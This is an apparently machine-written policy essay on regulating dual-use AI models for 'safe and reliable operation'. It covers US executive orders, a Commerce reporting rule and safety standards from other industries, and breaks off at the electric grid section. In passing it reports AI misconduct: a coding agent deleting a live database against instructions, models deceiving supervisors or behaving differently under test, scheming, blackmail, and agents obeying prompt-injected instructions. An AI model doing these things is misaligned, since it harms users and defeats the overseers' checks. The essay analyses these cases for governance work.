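# Safe and reliable operation as a legal standard for dual-use AI models, and how regulators could assess it

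## Where the goal comes from and what it covers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data that people can put to many uses, from answering questions to writing software. Some foundation models are also good at tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. US officials call these dual-use foundation models, after "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. In its explanation of a regulation proposed in September 2024, the US Department of Commerce wrote that the government had to take action, as needed, to ensure that such models "operate in a safe and reliable manner" (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed regulation's long list of definitions does not include "safe" or "reliable".

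The list includes "model" and "system". A model is a component that takes inputs and produces outputs. An AI system is the whole piece of software or equipment that works with a model inside it, such as a chatbot or a drone that steers by AI. The same model can be part of a harmless system and a dangerous one. An AI agent, a term that became common later, is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

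### The 2023 executive order

The goal is about a year older than the proposed rule. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, which he wrote would require "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" before systems go into use. "Reliable" describes the tests in that passage, but it describes the AI in the heading of section 4.2, "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI".

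Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. These companies would have to report their training activities and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers. They would also have to report who owned and held the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, and how they protected those weights. A third requirement was to share the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. Separately, anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power.

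The red-team results were the closest thing in the section to evidence of safety. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies were to include any results they had in four areas: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. All four are dangers from a model that works well. Despite the section's heading, the list does not cover how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work.

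Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. This 1950 Korean War law lets a president use loans, purchase commitments and other means to raise the output of critical goods, as CBS News explained in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Congress has since widened it to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. The Act defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and space. Commerce relied on a provision that lets the president demand reports and records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

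Because that law included a power to ask questions, the department could create a reporting duty without waiting for Congress. Keeping an unsafe model off the market would require a different kind of power, which section 4.2 did not invoke.

### Which models count

The definition of a dual-use foundation model has five parts. The model is trained on broad data, and the training generally uses self-supervision, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels written by people. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

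Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation, in which case the model's own behaviour would be dangerous even if nobody misused it.

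Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the unsafe capabilities. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous capability from being used or from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks its answers. If a developer applies both to a model that can write working attack code, the model still counts, even if ordinary customers cannot get it to produce that code. This is consistent with the wording on easy modification, since a person who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

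The clause matters for any standard built on this definition because it makes classification depend on what a model could do, while the model's safety in use depends heavily on what surrounds it. A developer cannot take a model out of the category by adding filters, so a regulator cannot conclude from the label alone that a product is unsafe.

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that people in AI often use "foundation model" more loosely than the order does, without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in a summary of the proposed rule that dual-use foundation models are often called "frontier AI".

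Phrases such as "high levels of performance" and "serious risk" require judgement, and nobody can apply them confidently to a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore added a trigger based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a company can calculate in advance. Until Commerce settled on something better, the duty to report would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity running at its maximum would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the maximum.

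### The 2024 proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for running export controls, was responsible for collecting the information. It first sent a one-off mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, on January 26, 2024. Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. In September the bureau proposed making the survey a standing requirement.

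Commerce gave four reasons. First, the government wanted to know whether American companies were developing enough of the newer models for the defence industry to build on. Manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, to remove noise from radar and other signals, and to respond faster to cyberattacks. Second, the models had to work safely and reliably in such products. Third, they had to withstand hostile actors who might try to disable or manipulate them. Fourth, the defence industry had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups using the models for their own ends, including to develop weapons.

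Commerce's single-paragraph argument for safe and reliable operation is that products containing these models may behave unpredictably or unreliably, which may lead to dangerous accidents. The government will find it difficult to use an unreliable product where the margin for error is small, as in defence work, where an accident can injure or kill. Commerce therefore wanted to know how developers train their models to respond to different kinds of inputs and how they have tested them for safety and reliability. It would use the answers to judge how far the defence industry could use a particular model and whether the government needed to intervene.

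This argument is sound for buyers assessing a particular product. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for drafting letters could make the same model unsuitable for radar software. But the duty to report fell on the model's developer, who may have little idea what other companies will build with it.

The worry about adversaries differs from the worry about accidents. A model that helps a terrorist group design a weapon is dangerous because it works, and a more reliable one would be worse. Yet Commerce wrote that to prepare for hostile use, the government needed information about the "safety and reliability" of models, including any dangerous capabilities that developers had found. The phrase therefore covered both accidents and misuse from the beginning, though regulators may learn very little about one from evidence about the other.

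Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or had acquired or built a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. Commerce raised the networking speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines stand in a single data centre. It left the biological models to a separate survey. Any training run of that size triggered this first step, whether or not the model met the five-part definition.

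The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce promised to treat everything it received as confidential.

The questions had to address four topics. Three came from the order: training activities and their protection, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming together with what the company had done to meet its safety objectives. The fourth was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities or risks of concern for national security. Commerce presented this topic as required by the order, but section 4.2 of the order lists only the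 first three. The fourth topic is the only one that mentions reliability, and it is a catch-all that does not specify any tests, tasks or test conditions.

Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large and well-resourced. It said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

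This procedure includes no test that a model could fail. A company whose red team found that its model gave good instructions for making a pathogen would fully comply by reporting this on time, while a company with a far safer model would break the rule by missing the deadline. Commerce wrote that the information would let the government determine "whether action is needed", but did not say what result would call for action or what the action would be. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security went further and described the information as vital for ensuring that these technologies meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed rule contains no such standards. The guidance that Biden had asked NIST for concerned how to conduct red-teaming, not how good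 the results have to be.

There is a case for collecting confidential filings before setting a threshold. A regulator that does not yet know what developers test, or how, cannot easily choose a threshold. A few years of filings might have shown what a reasonable one looked like, but the plan never reached that stage.

### What became of the order and the rule

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Federal policy since then has put American leadership in AI first. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), opens by tying that leadership to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains".

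Commerce appears never to have made the proposed rule final and shows no sign of planning to, but it is unclear whether it has formally withdrawn the proposal. Months after the revocation, Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), though that may have been a leftover entry. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* names its most important planned regulations for fiscal year 2026. The AI item there is about export controls, and the reporting rule is absent. The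 rule is also missing from the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in a 2026 summary of the agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, but that law firm covered only rules that affect trade, so the absence proves little.

The similar-sounding AI Diffusion Rule was a separate January 2025 measure on the export of advanced AI technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

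The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the proposal, is still in force. CBS News reported that the Trump administration invoked it in October 2026 to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, and the Department of Commerce still administers regulations for surveys of the defence industry. A later administration could probably ask AI developers the same questions without a new statute.

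The federal government has replaced the reporting duty with a voluntary arrangement. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give agencies early access to new models, mainly so that their cyber capabilities can be assessed. The Congressional Research Service describes this as an apparent shift from AI safety towards AI security. A presidential memorandum of the same month on AI for national security still requires reliability. The agencies concerned must ensure that the AI systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". As in Commerce's 2024 argument, reliability matters here because the government must be able to depend on what it buys.

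## What safe, reliable and operation each mean

In 2024, Commerce could have borrowed definitions of "safe" and "reliable" from NIST, its own measurement agency. NIST had published them in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and had taken them from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST is now revising the framework.

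Under these definitions, an AI system is safe if it does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST pairs reliability with validity. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

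Both definitions refer to conditions, so nobody can say whether a system is safe or reliable until someone has written those conditions down. For an AI model, operating conditions are the users, tools, permissions, inputs and safeguards that a claim of safety or reliability assumes. Evidence from one set of conditions may be useless in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to the subsystem's good record in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

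Reliability also depends on what someone requires of the system. A shop can validate a chatbot that handles refunds because the shop knows what a correct refund is. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, so its developer cannot validate it in this sense until someone decides what to use it for.

The ISO definition of safety is also too narrow for dual-use models, since it does not mention the national economy, which the 2023 executive order covered. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, defines safety more broadly as the absence of accidents, and an accident as any unplanned and unacceptable loss, including a loss of money or information. But "unplanned" does not fit misuse well, because a terrorist plans the loss. A standard for dual-use models would have to define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, whether the model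 fails or works as designed. Reliability can keep its engineering meaning, which is the probability that a system does what it is required to do under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of tasks.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson argues that engineers routinely confuse safety with reliability. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

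Slides from a USENIX conference talk by Leveson describe a similar problem in the Boeing 787, whose lithium batteries overheated in 2013. One software module was supposed to use fans and ducts to push battery smoke out of the aircraft. Another responded to low battery voltage by shutting down electronics, including the ventilation. With the ventilation off, the first module could not send the smoke outside the cabin, even though all the software met its requirements.

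A system can also be safe but unreliable. A fail-safe machine may break down often, but it stops in a harmless state. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable by definition, but Leveson notes that they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so. She concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

In an interview with MIT News, Leveson traced the confusion between safety and reliability to older machines. She explained that engineers could test simple electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove design errors before use, which left component failures as the main cause of accidents. Engineers can't test systems with a lot of software as thoroughly.

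Safety and reliability would largely be the same property if the list of requirements were complete. If the lander's requirements had included "do not shut down the engines above the surface", for example, its software would have failed them, and the accident would have counted as unreliability. But engineers learn that a requirement is missing when something goes wrong, and the list for a general-purpose model cannot be anywhere near complete.

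Leveson therefore separates requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxic material is reliable but unsafe. For an AI agent, finishing the task is the requirement, and leaving the customer's records intact is a constraint. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

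This also explains why a standard might need both words. A model that refuses every request would be very safe but useless. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety. That is reasonable if the goal is a system people can depend on, but it does not mean that making a system more reliable makes it safer.

### Two agents compared

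Consider two invented agents. Agent A completes 99% of its tasks, and 1 in 100 of its failures is destructive, for example because it deletes files that nobody can recover. Agent B completes only 90%, but just 1 in 10,000 of its failures is destructive. Over a million tasks each, the numbers look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 990,000 | 900,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |
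| Destructive failures | 100 | 10 |
| Destructive failures per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

B fails ten times as often as A but commits a tenth as many destructive acts per attempt. Someone who looked only at completion rates would pick A, the more dangerous agent. Counting per completed task hardly changes the comparison, since A commits one destructive act for every 9,900 completed tasks and B commits one for every 90,000.

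The rate of destructive acts is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are destructive. A's developer could therefore match B by cutting failures from 1% to 0.1%. It could also keep the failure rate the same and cut the destructive share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, perhaps by making the agent ask a person before it deletes anything. The second approach might be much easier, but a test of completion rates would not detect the improvement.

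But B's advantage depends on what happens to the tasks it fails to finish. Suppose employees redo every failed task and do something destructive in a share *h* of them. The total is then 100 + 10,000*h* destructive acts with agent A and 10 + 100,000*h* with agent B. These totals are equal when *h* is 1 in 1,000. If *h* is higher, a company that chooses B will have more destructive acts overall, even though B is the safer agent.

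Severity matters too. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint, multiplied by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If all of A's destructive acts were of low severity and all of B's of high severity, A's risk would be only 2.5 times B's, even though A commits such acts ten times as often. The safety scores, which are one minus the risk, would be 0.999975 for A and 0.99999 for B. Averaging them with other scores would hide the difference. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint. They point out that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average.

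Neither calculation shows whether 1 in 100,000 is good enough. That takes a numerical risk limit, which some other industries have.

### When reliability helps an attacker

In the two-agent example everyone is honest. With a malicious user, higher reliability can make things worse.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from a body within NIST, explains that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks to succeed, and that a model may help with only some of them. If a cyberattack has 20 steps and an AI agent must get all of them right, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 82% of the time. The improvement that gives an honest user a tenth as many errors therefore makes the attack nearly seven times as likely to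 succeed once the request has got past the safeguards. To keep the number of successful attacks the same, the safeguards would have to let through about a seventh as many malicious requests. The real difference in success rates is probably smaller, because attackers can retry failed steps and the less reliable agent gains more from retries.

A reliability figure means little unless it is clear whose requirements it measures. A developer that requires its model to refuse requests for help with an attack could call the model unreliable when it complies, but the attacker regards a refusal as the failure.

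A single standard of safe and reliable operation would therefore have to cover harm from three sources. A model may make a mistake in honest use, or it may help someone who misuses it to cause harm. It may also act against its operator's intent without anyone asking it to, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it.

These sources are not always treated separately. According to CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI*, the international scientific report on AI safety puts loss of control over autonomous systems under "malfunctions", together with bias and products used in the wrong environment. That grouping is awkward for a regulator because each source requires different evidence. Testing a model on a sample of ordinary tasks can show how often it makes unintentional errors, but it shows little about misuse, because attackers look for unusual inputs that work. The results may also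 be misleading for a model that acts against its operator's intent, if the model can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Most documents cover only part of the range. The U.S. AI Safety Institute addresses deliberate misuse and explicitly leaves out accidents. Rabanser and colleagues measure behaviour under natural variation and ordinary faults, and leave out attacks. A developer could do well on either assessment and still have a serious problem that the other would have revealed.

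Some incidents are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent reads and follows them. The result looks like an accident to the user and the operator, who are both honest, but the attacker caused it. The Replit deletion is harder to classify because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them, and the missing data would look the same in either case.

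### Who operates the model

Someone operates a model by running it inside a larger system, so Commerce's goal of safe and reliable operation leaves open whose conduct the standard would govern.

The easiest case is a model behind a company's interface. The developer runs it on computers it controls, so it can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. This control made it possible to carry out a 2026 US government order that Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, that it had to disable both for all customers. But other companies build and operate products that use such models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the model's owner may update it outside their control.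 A hospital's software may therefore be running on a different model from the one the hospital tested.

Giving an agent a customer's permissions divides control further. *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, argues that whoever configures an agent decides what it can access, and that responsibility should follow the decisions each party controls. Agent A from the example above could not delete any files if its customer gave it read-only access, but with an administrator's password it might do much worse than lose files. Its developer cannot honestly quote one rate of destructive acts for both cases, and the customer may not know which permissions the developer assumed.

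A rule that begins at release would miss a developer's earlier internal use of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a powerful model privately to make money on financial markets, or a misaligned model that helps to build its successors or watches over the company's security. Such a model is in operation even though it has no customers. A developer that sets out to cover internal use can still leave gaps. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that one of its models was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer. The safety case applied to "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes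 and under what oversight, and could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

A fine-tuned copy is a model that someone has trained further, usually on a small amount of data for a particular job. This can add abilities or weaken safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out two options. Government could require whoever modifies a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, or it could require the original developer to build in safeguards and limit what others may change. The first option puts the duty on the person who made the change, but there could be thousands of such people, many with little expertise. The second is easier to enforce because there are few original developers, but it makes them responsible for changes they may never see.

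Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model, remove its safeguards and modify it once its weights are published. The developer no longer operates the model and cannot recall it. NTIA's *Recommendations* state that harms from open models are difficult to undo after release, and that a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it has appeared in an open model.

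If the duty fell on whoever operates a model, the developer of an open model would have no obligations after publishing it, and the new operators might be anonymous or abroad. Making the developer responsible for all later operation would require it to guarantee the behaviour of strangers, which no developer could do. A law's wording can decide by accident who bears the duty. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay on a California bill that was later vetoed, criticises the bill for repeatedly using "deploy" and "release" without defining either, although a published file and a running service are very different.

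A more workable approach would treat publication as the last act that the developer controls. Before release, the developer would have to assess what the model could do if other people made easy modifications to it, which matches the wording in the 2023 executive order. The dispute would then be about how much confidence to demand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told NTIA that publishing weights is appropriate only if one can be confident that it will not cause catastrophic harm, though it thought the models of the time probably were not capable enough to do so. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and wanted the government to monitor the risks. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that closing access concentrates power in few hands, because people with the full model have far more power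 than people who can only use a restricted service. A safety test could easily miss this drawback.

### Whether a model can be safe in itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the idea of certifying a model as safe. Their argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly about misuse and can be set out in four premises.

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the model. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment behind it.
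2. The person misusing the model decides what it sees and can leave those facts out.
3. The model therefore cannot tell some harmful requests from harmless ones. It has to answer both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would block too much legitimate work. To be sure of never helping with phishing, a model would have to stop writing emails, and to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, it would have to refuse all bioengineering.

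They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, must sit outside the model. Because people can always misuse a model, red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than try to settle whether misuse is possible.

The first three premises are hard to dispute for requests like the phishing email, but the fourth is a matter of degree. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. Some capabilities are dangerous in most settings, and a developer may do better to remove them or make the model refuse. Suppose a share *p* of some kind of request is malicious, answering a malicious request does harm *H*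 on average, and answering an honest one brings benefit *B*. Refusing them all is better when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*. That will never be true for emails. For detailed help with a pathogen, *H* could be a million times *B*, and refusing would be better even if only one request in a million were malicious.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used, and they call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off. So the disagreement is about how many dangerous capabilities resemble pathogen design rather than email.

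In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that found little added risk from open models that automatically detect software flaws. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic considered one of its models so good at finding and exploiting serious flaws that it limited access to selected defenders. This supports O'Keefe, because the capability alone was reason for caution. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Anthropic responded by choosing who could use the model, and the same capability was useful to those defenders.

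Another reply is that only the developer can change the model before it reaches anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", but add that training can build in dangerous tendencies, such as deception, that users generally cannot detect or correct. If a model might blackmail its own user, rules about how people use it make little sense. The four premises do not apply here, because the problem is not that the model lacks information about a malicious person's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor claim less for their argument when the risk is not misuse.

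Where safety can be assessed is a separate question from who has to act. Even if safety can only be judged in context, the developer may be the only one able to fix a fault that appears in every context. For faults in permissions and supervision, the deployer may be the only one who can. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it. Better training may not make up for an exposed administrator password.

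Tests of a model alone are still useful, but they support a smaller claim than "safe". Kroll and colleagues call good results on such tests necessary but not enough to establish safety. The meaning of a result can depend on how the model is used. In comments on an earlier draft of the misuse guidance, CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits, gave the example of a model that tends to agree with its users. This tendency may be a fair sign that the model could manipulate people, but it matters much less in an app that sets reminders. Context can also change how much harm the same mistake does. Participants in the workshop covered by *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) noted that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

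Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be simpler, more specialized software instead of a general-purpose model. Such software would avoid the problem in settings such as a reactor's controls, but it would not stop a terrorist from using a general-purpose model.

One car safety standard offers a partial way around the problem by letting engineers analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, warn that this is difficult even for an electric motor. The analysis has to cover every arrangement a car might use, such as one motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses. Its developer could still name a limited set of operating conditions,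 show that the model is acceptably safe within them, and leave anyone who goes beyond them to produce their own evidence. The developer can enforce many of those conditions if it hosts the model, but can only advise users to follow them if it releases the weights.

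## How other regulated industries decide what is safe enough

A developer that has named a model's operating conditions still needs to know how safe the model must be within them. Older laws on aircraft, reactors, medical devices, power grids and cars use words as vague as "safe" and "reliable". Regulators have made those words usable with three kinds of rule.

A performance standard sets an outcome and leaves the method open. Under a US braking standard, for example, a new car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour has to stop within 70 metres. A management standard sets a process, such as looking for hazards, reducing them and keeping records, and inspectors check whether the company followed it. Under prior approval, nobody may sell or operate a product until a regulator agrees. The regulator may look at outcomes, the process or both. Most fields combine these forms, and the fields differ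 in who has to prove what.

| Field | Governing words | Approval first? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable" | Yes, for each type | The manufacturer shows that the design complies |
| Nuclear power | "Adequate protection" | Yes, for each plant | The applicant shows that the plant will meet the rules |
| Medical devices | "Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" | Yes, for the riskiest | The manufacturer supplies scientific evidence |
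| Electric grid | "Reliable operation" | No | Utilities keep proof of compliance, but the regulator must establish a violation |
| British workplaces | "So far as is reasonably practicable" | Usually not | The employer proves that it could not reasonably have done more |
| US cars | No "unreasonable risk" | No | The manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the government must prove a defect |
| US autonomous weapons | "Sufficient confidence" | Yes, usually twice | The military service satisfies senior officials |

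### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires that catastrophic failures of airliner systems be extremely improbable. It last revised this rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that the failure is not expected to happen in the combined operating lives of all aircraft of that type, or about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that cause only distress and perhaps injuries.

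Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit came from accident records and a round guess, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per 10 million hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had 100 failures that could cause an accident, so they allowed each a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours. Nobody could repeat this calculation for AI catastrophes, because there is no accident record or list of possible failures.

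No manufacturer could fly a new aircraft long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA treats the result as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Engineers must also assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

Aviation's numerical limit for catastrophic failures applies only once someone has classified a failure as catastrophic. Boeing gave unintended activation of a flight-control subsystem on the 737 MAX a lower rating because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds, and it let the subsystem depend on a single sensor. At Congress's instruction, the FAA's guidance now puts more weight on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond.

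Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't look up a failure rate for it as they could for a mechanical part. The FAA therefore judges software largely by how the manufacturer developed it. Manufacturers normally follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace the code back to written requirements and test that each condition in each decision can change the outcome. Meeting the objectives does not establish a failure rate. The standard would also be hard to apply to a large AI model, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote and that correspond to no particular requirement.

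The exemptions in the FAA's guidance may be more useful for AI than the probability rule itself. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some other evacuation equipment from the rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but does not define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the commission's regulations. Many of these regulations require safety features, such as emergency cooling, or require the applicant to analyse specified accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate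 protection requires, but may consider it when requiring improvements beyond that level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, which put the goal at 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths. Plant operators estimate the risk with models of how valves, pumps and people might fail in sequence, and usually compare the results with simpler targets, such as one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Missing a goal does not in itself make it illegal to operate a plant.

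A goal like this transfers badly to AI. A widely used model could harm people anywhere, so the equivalent of the people within a mile of a reactor is everyone. For 340 million Americans, a risk of 1 in 2 million a year comes to an average of 170 deaths a year. A model that kills 170 people every year would just meet the goal, and so would a model with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 170 million. Few people would find the two equally acceptable. A standard for catastrophic risk would therefore also need to limit the chance of very large accidents, roughly as the core damage target does for reactors.

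### Medical devices

US law requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" for medical devices. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations treat a device as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. A heart valve that sometimes fails can therefore count as safe. A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The manufacturer must support both claims with valid scientific evidence, which ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories but excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions.

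Only the riskiest medical devices go through full approval. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. An AI developer might make the same argument about a new model and its predecessor, but this would prove little if nobody had established that the predecessor was safe.

In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer describes what it will change, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. It can then update the device within the plan without a new application. A regulator of AI models that change every few weeks would need something similar.

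The balance of benefit and risk is harder to apply to dual-use models. A patient with an artificial heart valve gets the benefit and bears most of the risk. With a dual-use model, the benefits go mainly to users and the developer, while the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. The FDA also judges a device for its intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

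### The electric grid

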